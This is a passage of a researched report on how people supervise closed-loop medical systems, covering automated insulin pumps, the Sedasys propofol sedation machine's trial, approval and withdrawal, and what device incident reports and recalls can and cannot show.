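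The iLet, made by Beta Bionics, applies this idea by taking most dosing decisions away from the user. According to the review *Closed-loop therapy*, users still have to announce meals but do not have to count carbohydrates. They have fewer settings to get wrong and fewer ways to overrule the algorithm.

A trial that compares the iLet with a person's usual treatment cannot show whether this restriction helps. If glucose improves, the algorithm might account for the whole improvement, and users might have done even better with more control. Comparing two versions of the same device, one with the extra controls and one without, would test the restriction directly.

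Some people probably also need the controls. One woman in the menstrual cycle study says she needs a lot more insulin for at least a week before her period. She can predict this change, but an algorithm that can't may adapt too slowly. If her settings were removed, she would still have a reason to intervene, and might start announcing meals she had not eaten to get more insulin.

The German woman who entered carbohydrates she had not eaten did so to get extra insulin, after changing her settings had not worked. She may well have been right that her body needed it, but the algorithm treats such entries as real food. If a person normally takes 1 unit for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, 20 invented grams could lead to up to 2 extra units. If that person's insulin needs have already returned to normal, those 2 units could lower their glucose by 100 mg/dL, using the sensitivity in the earlier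 example. A doctor or parent who later reads the record will also see a meal that never happened.

A direct control would be safer than a false entry. CamAPS FX, a hybrid system described by Boughton and colleagues, has a "Boost" setting that makes the algorithm more aggressive and an "Ease Off" setting that makes it less so. A user can ask for more insulin without reporting food they haven't eaten, and the record shows what they asked for, though the request could still be a mistake.

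People who build their own systems, with open-source software such as Loop or AndroidAPS, have chosen to have more control. A 47-year-old Australian woman in the menstrual cycle study describes raising her insulin sensitivity setting from 5 to 9 after talking to other users. The setting is the amount by which one unit of insulin is expected to lower glucose, so the software now calculates a dose about 44% smaller to correct the same high reading. She reports that her glucose became steady.

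Her change may have corrected a setting that was badly wrong for her, and the commercial design with the fewest settings would not have let her make it. But one person's account cannot rule out other explanations, and people who build their own medical devices are unlikely to be typical users. The interviews show that some experienced users value the extra control, but they don't show that most people would use it well. Manufacturers have still learned from these systems, and one approved commercial design is based on Loop.

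### What would show that an override was right?

A good outcome after an override does not show that the override was needed. If glucose falls after an extra dose, the user may believe the dose was necessary even if the loop would have brought glucose down anyway. Similarly, an anaesthetist who takes over when BIS is at its peak will often see it fall through regression to the mean. Both people learn to trust their intervention whether or not it helped.

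To judge an override, we need to know what would have happened without it. Researchers could replay a recorded case in a computer model of the patient, once with the intervention and once without. This takes few resources and harms nobody, but the accuracy of the result depends on the model. The comparison would be least reliable for the unusual patients whose supervisors have the most reason to step in.

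Randomised trials would give better evidence. Researchers could not ethically forbid an anaesthetist to act when a patient seems to be in danger, but they could randomise less dangerous decisions. For example, when a user without ketones asked for an extra correction dose, the pump could randomly either deliver it at once or first show how much insulin the loop had already given. Comparing glucose over the next few hours would show whether the immediate doses helped. None of the studies described here randomly allowed some overrides and prevented or delayed others, so they do not show how often people were right.

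Whether people should be able to override the machine depends on how much harm overrides prevent and cause, as well as how often they are right. Suppose a supervisor faces 1,000 decisions and the machine is wrong in 10. The supervisor overrides 9 of those 10, but also overrides 5% of the 990 correct decisions, which is about 50. Only 9 of the 59 overrides, or 15%, are right. Allowing overrides still reduces total harm if each machine error they prevent would have done more than about 5.6 times as much harm as an unnecessary override (50 ÷ 9).

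An anaesthetist who briefly takes over a pump that was working properly probably does little harm, while an uncorrected overdose could be very serious, so overriding could be worthwhile even if most overrides are mistaken. An unnecessary extra dose of insulin, however, can cause dangerously low glucose within hours, whereas waiting a little longer for the loop to bring down a high reading usually does much less harm. Waiting becomes more dangerous if the tubing has failed and ketones are building up, so it is very useful to test for ketones and check what the pump has already delivered before adding a dose.

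## What happened when Sedasys let teams without anaesthetic training supervise propofol?

In a trial of 1,000 patients, gastroenterologists and nurses who gave propofol with the Sedasys machine kept colonoscopy patients better supplied with oxygen than teams using the standard sedatives did. They may also have sedated more patients too deeply. The FDA approved the machine on condition that its manufacturer study how reliably such teams respond to alarms. That study stopped after 51 patients, so the trial remains the best evidence, though it didn't measure how attentive the teams were, only patients' oxygen levels.

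Ethicon Endo-Surgery, a Johnson & Johnson company, made Sedasys for adults having a colonoscopy or an upper endoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the mouth to examine the stomach. US labelling restricts propofol to people trained in general anaesthesia. Gastroenterology teams without that training normally use midazolam, a slower sedative, with an opioid painkiller. Sedasys was the first device to expand who could give propofol for these procedures.

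### How the machine and the team divided the work

The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes how Sedasys worked. A clinician chose a dose rate, up to 75 µg/kg/min at the start. The machine calculated a loading dose from the patient's weight, gave it over three minutes, and then continued at the chosen rate. It monitored blood oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. To test how awake the patient was, it played a spoken request and vibrated a handset, which the patient had to squeeze. If the patient stopped responding, the machine restricted increases in the dose.

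Sedasys was half of a closed loop, because it could reduce the dose by itself but only a person could raise it. Egan, an anaesthetist, describes it in *Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation (CAPS)* as a pump and a set of monitors joined by an alarm system that can interrupt the drug. He had advised Ethicon and owned a small stake in Scott Laboratories, which now holds the Sedasys approval.

Sedasys had two levels of alarm. A yellow alarm sounded when oxygen saturation fell to 92% or breathing slowed. The machine paused the propofol until the problem cleared, then restarted it at a lower rate. A red alarm for low oxygen or absent breathing stopped the propofol until a person restarted it. Red alarms for other problems, such as low blood pressure, left the drug running, because oversedation is often not the cause and a doctor needs to work out what is.

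The machine also gave oxygen, normally at 2 litres a minute. It raised the flow to 8 litres when saturation fell below 96% and to 12 when saturation fell to 88% or less.

Clinicians could press a button to give an extra 0.25 mg/kg of propofol if the patient became uncomfortable. This button was the weakest part of the safety design. The only thing that blocked an extra dose was a 90-second wait after the previous one. During a yellow or red alarm for low oxygen or absent breathing, the machine displayed a warning but still gave the dose if the clinician went ahead. One extra dose contained as much propofol as 3.3 minutes of infusion at the maximum starting rate. A clinician who pressed the button as often as possible would give at least 125 µg/kg/min in extra doses alone.

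Leaving the extra-dose button active during an alarm can be justified, because the alarm is false if an oxygen probe has slipped off a finger, and a patient in pain may need more sedation. But the automatic stop therefore protected patients only from the infusion, and the supervisor had to judge whether the alarm was real. In the trial, staff gave at least one extra dose in 267 of 347 colonoscopies (77%), and extra doses made up 27% of the propofol. The FDA did not report how many extra doses were given during an alarm.

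Some patients could not use the handset, for example because of deafness or severe arthritis. A clinician judged whether these patients were responsive and answered the machine's prompts for them. The machine then had no independent check on the sedation level, and a clinician who answered without looking at the patient would have made the test useless.

### The trial

Before the main trial, Ethicon ran two small studies, one in the United States and one in Belgium, with 96 patients in total. An anaesthetist operated Sedasys for the first half of the patients, and a gastroenterologist and nurse operated it for the second half, with an anaesthetist present. This is one of the few comparisons of different supervisors using the same machine. The oxygen-shortfall score, explained below, averaged 6 with the anaesthetists and 12 with the teams (p = 0.54). With 48 patients in each group and no randomisation,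 the studies could have missed a large difference. They also didn't test the teams working without an anaesthetist in the room.

In the main trial, investigators at eight US sites randomly assigned 1,000 patients to propofol with Sedasys or to the site's usual sedation, nearly always midazolam and an opioid. In both groups, a nurse without training in general anaesthesia gave the drugs under a gastroenterologist's direction, and no anaesthetist had to attend.

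The main outcome combined how often, how far and how long a patient's oxygen saturation fell below 90%, ignoring dips of 15 seconds or less. A patient who spent a minute at 85%, five points below the threshold, would score about 5 × 60 = 300.

| | Colonoscopy, Sedasys | Colonoscopy, usual sedation | Upper endoscopy, Sedasys | Upper endoscopy, usual sedation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 358 | 363 | 138 | 141 |
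| Average oxygen-shortfall score | 17.8 | 98.8 | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Oxygen below 90% for over 15 seconds | 5% | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| No breathing for over 30 seconds | 35% | 33% | 38% | 40% |
| Average recovery time (minutes) | 2.7 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 7.0 |

The difference in scores was statistically significant for colonoscopy (p = 0.004) but not for upper endoscopy (p = 0.315). For the two procedures combined, the scores were 23.6 and 88.0 (p = 0.028), according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesia*.

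A few patients and one site contributed most of the total. That site accounted for about 70% of the usual-sedation group's colonoscopy score and 85% of the Sedasys group's. The FDA repeated the analysis without the two worst sites and found that Sedasys still did better. The high share from one site suggests that a patient's risk of low oxygen depended heavily on where they had the procedure, perhaps because of differences in patients, dosing or staff.

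Patients stopped breathing about as often with Sedasys as without it. Its advantage may therefore have come partly from how the machine responded, by pausing the drug and increasing the oxygen. Patients in the other group also received at least 2 litres of oxygen a minute, but no machine increased it for them. The trial cannot separate the effects of the extra oxygen, the automatic pauses and the different drugs. Extra oxygen can also keep saturation normal for a while after breathing has slowed. This gives the team more time but hides the problem from anyone who watches only the oxygen reading. Partly for this reason, Sedasys measured exhaled carbon dioxide, which shows directly whether a patient is breathing.

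Sedation became deeper than intended in 12 of 496 Sedasys patients (2.4%) and 5 of 504 patients given usual sedation (1.0%). The difference of 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly −0.2 to 3.0) could be due to chance. In the most serious cases, five patients with Sedasys and one with usual sedation briefly entered general anaesthesia, according to the FDA's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2011), a notice about Ethicon's appeal. Ethicon replied that none of the five Sedasys patients stopped breathing or had low oxygen levels.

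Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System* (2013) nevertheless announced that the machine reduces the "risks associated with oversedation", meaning that patients in the trial had fewer and milder falls in oxygen. The FDA listed one risk of the machine, more frequent deeper-than-intended sedation. Both statements fit the data, because patients may have become too deeply sedated more often with Sedasys but came to less harm from low oxygen in this trial.

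### From refusal to approval

Ethicon applied for approval in March 2008. In May 2009 an FDA advisory panel voted 8 to 2 in favour, with conditions. All ten members wanted one person, with at least a nurse's training, to do nothing but monitor the machine and manage the patient's airway. Nine wanted training in advanced airway care and the drugs involved. The panel also asked for a gradual launch and a study of the machine in use.

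The FDA's device centre nevertheless refused approval in February 2010 and issued a formal denial that October. It regarded the cases of deep sedation as a "serious safety signal" and did not accept Ethicon's proposed training as a remedy because nobody had tested whether the training worked. Ethicon argued that the trial had tested it, since the investigators had taken the training and their patients had done well. This is some evidence for the training, but every Sedasys team had it, so the trial could not show whether it made any difference. The trial also included too few emergencies to show that the teams could handle one.

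Ethicon and the FDA's device centre also disagreed about the comparison group. Ethicon had compared Sedasys with the sedation it would replace, while the device centre wanted a comparison with propofol given without the machine by people trained in general anaesthesia. Ethicon's comparison is more useful to a patient whose only other option is midazolam. The FDA's would have been a better test of whether a machine plus a short course can substitute for anaesthetic training, which was the new and controversial part of the proposal.

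The FDA scheduled a hearing on the dispute for December 2011, but Ethicon dropped its appeal after the agency agreed to look at the refusal again, according to FDAnews' *Ethicon Drops Sedasys PMA Appeal As FDA Agrees to “Expeditious” Review* (2011). Approval followed on 3 May 2013, three years after Europe and Canada had approved the machine. The FDA's conditions put back much of the human supervision that Sedasys might have removed:

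- The person giving the sedation had to have no other task during the procedure.
- That person had to complete training in propofol's effects on the heart and breathing. An independent society of anaesthetic specialists developed a course that combined online teaching with five simulated scenarios.
- An anaesthesia professional had to be on site and immediately available in an emergency.

The FDA accepted that the course went beyond the sedation training gastroenterology teams usually receive, but doubted that it could replace an anaesthetist's hands-on experience. The on-site requirement was therefore provisional, and Ethicon could have it lifted if two further studies went well.

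### The two required studies

In the alarm-response study, Ethicon would have observed the supervisors directly. It planned to enrol 866 patients having routine procedures and record every fall in oxygen saturation to 92% or below and how the team responded. The team had to assess the patient urgently after a yellow alarm and treat the patient appropriately after a red one. A committee would have judged any apparent failure. The FDA expected teams to respond to every alarm, and a single confirmed failure would have kept the on-site requirement in place.

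That standard is hard for the teams to meet, yet meeting it would be fairly weak evidence that they reliably answer alarms. The plan was to have 840 patients left after 3% dropped out. About 7% of Sedasys patients in the main trial had oxygen saturation below 90% for more than 15 seconds, which would be 59 of the 840. If each of them produced one alarm and the teams missed 1 alarm in 100, there would be a 45% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.99⁵⁹). But if the teams answered all 59, their true miss rate could still be as high as 5%. There would probably have been more alarms, because the yellow alarm sounded at 92%, so the standard would have been somewhat harder to meet and the evidence somewhat stronger. Teams who knew someone was recording their responses may also have been more alert than usual.

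The rescue study was much larger, with 7,430 patients. It would have counted how often an anaesthesia professional had to physically manage a patient's airway because the team could not. The aim was to show with 99% confidence that this happened in no more than 1 patient in 1,000. One rescue was allowed if a fault in the training had not caused it, but a second would have kept the on-site requirement in place.

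The rule of three does not fit here, because it assumes no events at all and 95% confidence. If each patient has a chance *p* of needing rescue, the probability of at most one rescue among *n* patients is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

The first term is the chance of no rescues, and the second is the chance of exactly one. With *p* at 1 in 1,000, the study needs enough patients to bring the sum of the two terms down to 1%. When *p* is small, the sum is approximately e⁻ᵐ × (1 + *m*), where *m* = *n* × *p* is the expected number of rescues. This equals 0.01 when *m* is about 6.64, so *n* is about 6,640. If no rescues were allowed, about 4,600 patients would be enough.

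The FDA's figure of 7,430 is larger than 6,640. It matches a two-sided 99% confidence interval, which allows only a 0.5% chance of error on the side that matters here and so requires an *m* of 7.43. The planned study was therefore slightly stricter than its stated aim. A machine with a true rescue rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, would still have had a 17% chance of failing the study by needing two or more rescues.

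The FDA's *Post-Approval Studies (PAS) Database* lists both studies as terminated. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Sedasys Post Approval Study Users Response to System Alarms* reports that the alarm study enrolled 51 patients, all at one site. If low oxygen was as common as in the main trial, about four of them would have had a serious fall in saturation, so even a correct response every time would be weak evidence of how reliably teams respond.

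### Use in hospitals

*One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2017) gives the most detailed account of ordinary use. It covers Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle, the first US hospital to use Sedasys routinely. Between September 2014 and August 2015, 17 gastroenterologists and specially trained nurses there used the system for 2,677 colonoscopies.

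Twenty patients had mild falls in blood oxygen, which staff treated by lifting the chin and reducing or pausing the propofol. Two had larger falls and needed help breathing through a mask for less than a minute. Nobody needed an emergency breathing tube, an unplanned hospital stay or treatment for a permanent injury. Patients recovered in 31 minutes on average, compared with 45.6 minutes for patients who had midazolam and fentanyl at the same hospital the year before.

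These results are reassuring but have limits. Two mask ventilations in 2,677 patients are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 425. They would have counted against the FDA's limit of one rescue only if an anaesthesia professional held the mask, because the main measure was rescues by those professionals. The study was retrospective and had no comparison group for adverse events, which Lin and colleagues collected only for the Sedasys patients. Five of the investigators, including Lin, had been consultants for Sedasys.

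The Seattle teams also used the machine differently from the trial teams. Their patients received 251 mg of propofol on average, compared with 105 mg for colonoscopy patients in the trial. This could be because procedures were longer, patients received less painkiller, or teams preferred deeper sedation once the trial's rules no longer applied. The approval covered only healthy patients and those with mild disease, yet 1.4% of the Seattle patients, about 37 people, had severe disease. Neither difference seems to have caused serious harm, but both show that supervisors may use a machine on patients, and at doses, that its trial hardly covered.

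The only recall was over damage to the control unit's plastic, not the algorithm. In May 2015 Ethicon found that the plastic was degrading because hospitals were cleaning the unit with methods not in the instructions. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*, a copy of the FDA's record, shows that the agency put the recall in Class 1, its most serious category. PlainRecalls' *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* lists 14 affected units, which suggests the launch was small.

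After Sedasys was withdrawn, some clinicians adapted its protocol so that nurses could run the propofol infusion themselves, without the computer. *Nurse-Administered Propofol Continuous Infusion Sedation* reports that four patients sedated this way needed brief mask ventilation, compared with eight in a Sedasys group and three in a midazolam and fentanyl group, and describes the complication rates as similar. If that is right, patient selection, low doses and a trained nurse with no other duties may have accounted for much of the machine's safety record. A randomised comparison of the same nurses with and without the automatic pauses would test this.

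### Why Ethicon withdrew it

Ethicon announced the withdrawal of Sedasys in March 2016. Gapinski's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System* quotes the company's explanation that it wanted to concentrate on faster-growing products. Johnson & Johnson had just announced about 3,000 job cuts in its medical device business, and only a handful of facilities were using the machine. Ethicon denied that safety played a part, and nothing in the trial or the Seattle series contradicts this.

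Poor sales are the best-supported explanation, and the way US insurers pay for colonoscopy probably accounts for much of the problem. According to AORN's *The Sinking of Sedasys*, the machine cost $150 to $200 per patient, compared with $600 to $2,000 for an anaesthesia professional. But that professional usually bills the insurer separately, while the facility had to pay for Sedasys supplies out of its fixed fee for the procedure, so using the machine saved the insurer money but lost the facility money. Staff at Loma Linda University in California first used Sedasys for every eligible colonoscopy patient, but later reserved it for people who were hard to sedate by other means, because it cost more and took longer to set up.

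The sedation itself also put some clinicians off. Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, blame the machine's inability to deepen sedation by itself, its slow dosing and the limit of moderate sedation. The complaint about speed is plausible, because the loading dose took three minutes and staff had to wait another three between increases in the infusion rate, while the average procedure in Ethicon's early studies lasted less than seven. Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara (2014), in *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation*, had already warned that endoscopy often needs deep sedation. In Seattle, however, only four patients were markedly agitated or uncomfortable from too little sedation, so teams who chose their patients carefully and used higher doses could apparently sedate them well enough.

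There is little evidence that fear of lawsuits kept buyers away. According to AORN, William Landess, a nurse anaesthetist and lawyer who ran a hospital group's anaesthesia services, suspected that facilities did not want the liability. He also said that some wanted to use Sedasys in place of an anaesthesia provider, which the approval did not allow. Jeffrey Apfelbaum, a former president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists, thought the FDA's language did not make clear how close the anaesthesia professional had to be. The approval requires this person to be on site but sets no maximum time for reaching the patient.

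Professional opposition may have slowed adoption. Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) reports that the society campaigned against the machine and backed down once the FDA had limited it to routine procedures. After the approval, the society planned to review the restrictions and meet the company to discuss supervision and training, according to Becker's ASC's *ASA launches response to FDA's approval of SEDASYS sedation system*. Apfelbaum said he was disappointed by the withdrawal. If the opposition had an effect, it was probably to encourage tight restrictions, although the FDA had its own reasons for them.

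The effects of the restrictions and the poor sales are hard to separate. A facility that already had to keep an anaesthesia professional on site saved less by leaving that person out of the room, and a clinic without one could not use Sedasys at all. Only the two required studies could have lifted the restriction, and few facilities had machines to run them on. There were enough patients, however. Andrew Ross, head of gastroenterology at Virginia Mason and one of the consultants among Lin's co-authors, told AORN that his hospital alone had used Sedasys in more than 8,000 procedures, which is more than the rescue study needed. But routine use did not include the study's formal review of every rescue.

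## What do incident reports show, and what do they miss?

Ethicon never finished the study that would have reviewed every Sedasys rescue. Without studies like that, the main public record of what goes wrong in ordinary use is the incident reports that companies, hospitals and patients file. These reports describe how closed-loop insulin systems fail, often in useful detail. They can't show how often the systems fail or how often supervisors catch a failure in time. There are hardly any public reports on closed-loop anaesthesia.

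### How an incident becomes a report

Under the US FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, a manufacturer must tell the FDA within 30 calendar days of learning that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

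Hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within 10 working days. They do not have to report malfunctions, and patients and parents do not have to report anything. A parent whose child's pump fails may phone the company's helpline, and the company then decides whether the complaint describes a reportable event.

Incidents that a supervisor catches can go unreported. If an anaesthetist notices that a pump has stopped and takes over before the patient is harmed, the hospital does not have to report it to anyone. The manufacturer might have to report the malfunction, but only if it finds out.

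Suppose a device develops 1,000 faults, and supervisors catch 950 of them before anyone is hurt. If half of the 50 injuries are reported but only 1% of the catches are, the incident database will contain 25 injuries and about 10 catches. Someone who read only the database would think supervisors miss about seven faults in ten, when they actually miss one in twenty.

### Why the FDA's database gives no rates

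US reports go into a public database called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. Each report has a written account of the event, along with dates, details of the device, and codes for the device problem and the effect on the patient.

The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the database's reports to calculate rates, follow trends or compare devices. Many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, and the database doesn't record how often people use each device. A company can also file a report without admitting that its device caused the harm, and the report doesn't establish that it did.

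Device incident reports are plentiful, but many are incomplete or late. Krouwer, in *Adverse Event Causes From 2022 for Four Continuous Glucose Monitors*, counts 281,963 adverse events for glucose sensors in 2022, but finds that the codes manufacturers chose are not always clear or appropriate. An Associated Press analysis, carried by Medical Xpress (2018), found that Medtronic had left the device problem code off virtually all of its more than 150,000 reports of deaths and injuries related to insulin pumps. Schneider (2025), in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*, describes a study of reports from September 2019 to December 2022, in which nearly 30% were late or had missing or invalid dates.

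Ferguson and Lin (2024), in *Themes, Rates, and Risk of Adverse Events of the Artificial Pancreas*, calculated rates anyway. They found 101 reports on four automated insulin pumps and assumed that only 1 event in 100 reaches MAUDE. They then divided by their own estimates of sales, because manufacturers keep the real figures confidential:

rate = reports × 100 ÷ pumps sold

Tandem: 1 × 100 ÷ 200,000 = 50 per 100,000 pumps

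Medtronic: 97 × 100 ÷ 350,000 ≈ 2,771 per 100,000 pumps

Medtronic's calculated rate is 55 times Tandem's. Ferguson and Lin argue that the comparison is fair because they used the same multiplier for every company, but a shared multiplier is fair only if every company's events are equally likely to reach the database.

Their search also seems to have missed nearly all incident reports. It found one report on Tandem's t:slim X2 between 2016 and September 2023, yet a single fault in that pump's phone app led to 224 reported injuries in early 2024. The 55-fold gap is therefore not good evidence about which pump is safer.

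Randomised trials are a better source of rates, because researchers know how many people used each device and for how long, but the trials are small. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found eight cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of ketones, among 519 young people in six trials. Seven were in the automated groups and one was in the control groups. The reported rate ratio is 2.24, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.13 to 4.42, which looks much too narrow for eight cases. The usual formula gives a standard error of √(1/7 + 1/1) ≈ 1.07 on the log scale, so the true ratio could be about eight times higher or lower than the estimate. These results are a reason to study whether automated pumps cause more ketoacidosis, but there are too few cases to tell.

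### What the user could have seen

Incident reports are more useful for learning how devices fail. The table groups insulin cases by type of failure. Companies or users have linked the injuries and deaths to the failure, but the link may not have been proved.

| Failure | Case | Harm reported | What the user could have noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sensor readings | Abbott FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors, November 2025 | 860 serious injuries, 7 deaths | A mismatch with symptoms or a finger-prick test |
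| Pump failure | Insulet Omnipod 5 pods, March 2026 | 476 serious injuries, no deaths | High glucose that extra insulin did not bring down |
| Power failure | Tandem t:connect phone app, March 2024 | 224 injuries, no deaths | A falling battery level and low-battery alerts |
| Software fault | Beta Bionics iLet, March 2026 | No count given | A delayed sensor reading |
| Undelivered alerts | Diabetes apps on smartphones, February 2025 | Possible deaths and serious harm, no count given | Nothing, unless they checked the alerts |
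| Mistaken input | About 100 new Omnipod 5 users, 2026 | 7 user errors | Their own entry or setting, if they rechecked it |

**False sensor readings** are hard to spot because a wrong number can look normal. According to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, some Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors gave readings below the true glucose level. People who believed them might eat carbohydrate they didn't need or skip insulin that they needed. A closed loop given the same reading would cut the insulin by itself, as happened to the boy in Altnickel's case report when he lay on his sensor. The FDA's figures don't separate people using a closed loop from people dosing by hand, so they don't show whether automation made the harm worse.

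Abbott told users to do a finger-prick test whenever a reading didn't match their symptoms or expectations. This is sensible, but a person whose loop has worked well for months may no longer have much sense of what the reading should be.

The count of injuries also depends on publicity. When Abbott announced the problem in November 2025, it had received reports of 736 severe events, 57 of them in the United States, and seven deaths, all outside the United States. By 7 January the number of reported serious injuries had reached 860. Some of the additional reports may describe older events that people connected with the sensor only after hearing about the recall.

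**Pump failures** can also occur without an alarm. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* reports that some Omnipod 5 pods, which are small disposable pumps that stick to the skin, had a small tear in the internal tubing, so insulin could leak inside the pod. Some leaks triggered an alarm and others did not. The system might also warn that it had restricted automated delivery, but according to a copy of the recall record on Beudamed, that alert is triggered by persistent high glucose and maximum insulin delivery, not by the leak.

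The best clue to the defect was glucose that stayed high despite more insulin, and the right response was to change the pod. But the new pod could have the same defect, because all the pods in a box come from the same manufacturing lot. A user who changed the pod and saw no improvement might reasonably have decided that the pod was not the cause. Insulet first wrote to customers on 12 March, but did not make clear until an update on 10 April that users might not be able to detect the defect.

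A second Omnipod recall followed in May, this time for a tear just above the skin. The FDA's notice, also titled *Insulin Pump Recall*, lists wet skin and the smell of insulin as possible signs. Insulet had reported 24 serious injuries and no deaths by 20 May. A parent following the glucose readings on a phone would miss the smell, which the wearer might notice.

Medtronic's MiniMed business began another recall in February 2026, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall MiniMed 770G System* (2026). Its pumps can deliver too much insulin when they are above the point where the tube enters the body, and too little when they are below it. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1743-2026* shows that the problem affects the whole 600 series, including the 670G, which people began wearing in 2017. Incident reports may have failed to expose the problem for years because a user whose glucose fell because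 of the pump's height would have had many likelier explanations, such as a miscounted meal.

**Power failure** can result from software meant to help people supervise a pump, even though a visible battery level should make this kind of failure easier to supervise. The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* concerns an iPhone app that lets users view and partly control their insulin pump. The app kept crashing and restarting, and the extra Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery. When a pump shut down, it stopped delivering insulin.

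Tandem advised users to charge the pump at the first low-battery alert and to have it nearly fully charged before going to sleep. Some batteries kept draining after the first update, and the company did not release the final fix until August 2024. The FDA lists 224 reported injuries by 15 April, while the trade magazine 24x7 reports that Tandem counted 107 confirmed adverse events, including two hospital admissions. The difference probably arises largely because one figure covers reported injuries and the other confirmed events, but it shows that counts vary by source even for one well-defined fault.

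**Software faults** can change what the user has to do while the device looks much the same. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall iLet ACE Pump* (2026) covers 1,080 units of Beta Bionics' iLet. Readings from one type of sensor could arrive late, and the pump could then switch to dosing without the sensor. It still gave background insulin and any meal doses the user requested. But to have it correct high glucose or hold back insulin when glucose was low, users had to enter readings from a blood test, which is a lot to ask of people who normally leave most dosing decisions to the device.

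Other faults make the machine do too much. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026* describes a defect in Tandem's Control-IQ+ software that could cause an unexpected automatic correction dose, which might lead to low glucose. The user could see the dose only after the software had triggered it.

In October 2025 Tandem also corrected a software fault in its Mobi pump, which has a small motor that vibrates to alert the user. According to ItsRecalled, the software sometimes wrongly registered a failure of this motor, stopped the insulin and displayed a malfunction message. Mugglehead reports that more than 17,700 US pumps had the faulty software, with four serious injuries and no deaths. The FDA warns against comparing devices in this way, so we can't conclude that the clear message kept the number of injuries low.

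**Undelivered alerts** leave the user with no sign that anything is wrong. By February 2025, the FDA had received reports from people who thought they had set up their phone alerts but did not get or hear them, and some of these cases may have contributed to deaths (American Hospital Association, 2025). The FDA (2025) blames phone settings such as "do not disturb", wireless earphones and car audio that change the volume, and operating system updates that the diabetes app does not support.

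A phone can also put an app into "deep sleep" if its owner hasn't opened it for a while. This is a problem for closed-loop apps, because the better the loop works, the less reason the user has to open the app.

The FDA recommends checking alert settings at least once a month, and after any update or new accessory. If something silences the alerts at a random time and the user checks only once a month, the alerts will stay silent for about two weeks on average. In 2016, *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* argued that safety should not depend on alarms sent to other people through a remote monitoring app, partly because the transmission can fail.

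Undelivered alerts also complicate the evidence on alarm fatigue. When a parent does not respond to a child's glucose alarm at night, the parent may have slept through it or ignored it, or the phone may not have sounded.

**Mistaken input** appears in none of these FDA notices, probably because a recall corrects a product and not its user. The closest evidence comes from *Looking Beyond Glycaemic Control* (2026), which followed about 100 people with type 1 diabetes for a year after they started using the Omnipod 5. It recorded seven cases of user error, such as choosing the wrong mode or giving an inappropriate dose, and one faulty sensor. Two people stopped using the system because of safety concerns related to user error. There were six hospital visits or admissions for high glucose or ketoacidosis, and the researchers attributed none of them to pump failure. The group is small, but these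 results suggest that recall notices greatly underrepresent users' mistakes.

### Why anaesthesia has so few public cases

The Sedasys recall over degrading plastic is one of the few public records of incidents with automated sedation or anaesthesia. Staff using the Nihon Kohden system set up two pumps in reverse order, but we know this only because it happened during a trial.

The lack of public incidents is weak evidence that closed-loop anaesthesia is safe. Few hospitals use fully closed-loop systems. If one malfunctions, an anaesthetist who notices can switch to manual control and finish the operation, and a hospital in the United States would not have to report the malfunction.

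The best substitute is evidence on failures of ordinary infusion pumps and vaporisers. These devices do not adjust the dose to the patient's response, so their failure rates do not apply to closed-loop systems, but a closed-loop system would use many of the same pumps, tubes and syringes.

The largest study, the 5th National Audit Project (NAP5), collected reports from the UK and Ireland of accidental awareness, in which a patient is conscious during surgery under general anaesthesia and remembers it afterwards. *Preventive strategies for reducing intraoperative awareness* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the audit's rate as 1 in 19,600 anaesthetics, rising to about 1 in 8,000 when patients received muscle relaxants. These drugs stop a patient from moving, which removes one of the clearest signs of waking. Of 110 definite or probable cases, reviewers judged 81 (74%) avoidable.

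Unlike MAUDE, NAP5 estimated the total number of anaesthetics, which was about 2.8 million. But it relied on patients to report awareness themselves. When researchers interview patients after surgery, they consistently find awareness in about 1 in 1,000 or more. At that rate, 2.8 million anaesthetics would produce about 2,800 cases, while the audit's rate implies about 140. If the interview rate is accurate, about 95% of cases never reached the audit. The true gap may be smaller, because repeated questioning could lead some patients to mistake a dream or a memory of waking up afterwards for awareness.

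Many of the errors were simple. According to Chen and colleagues, staff set propofol pumps to a fixed rate that was too low, forgot to turn on the vaporiser, or turned it off too early. About 17 of the NAP5 cases came from drug errors in which a patient received a muscle relaxant while still awake. In a separate set of 1,029 equipment incidents from England and Wales, 53 involved infusion pumps. Their causes included an undetected software error, an improperly seated syringe plunger and a misread syringe size.

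Ordinary pumps can also fail without sounding an alarm. *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* examined 70 adverse events and attributed 15 to alarm failures. No alarm sounded in 10 of these, and the other 5 were false alarms.

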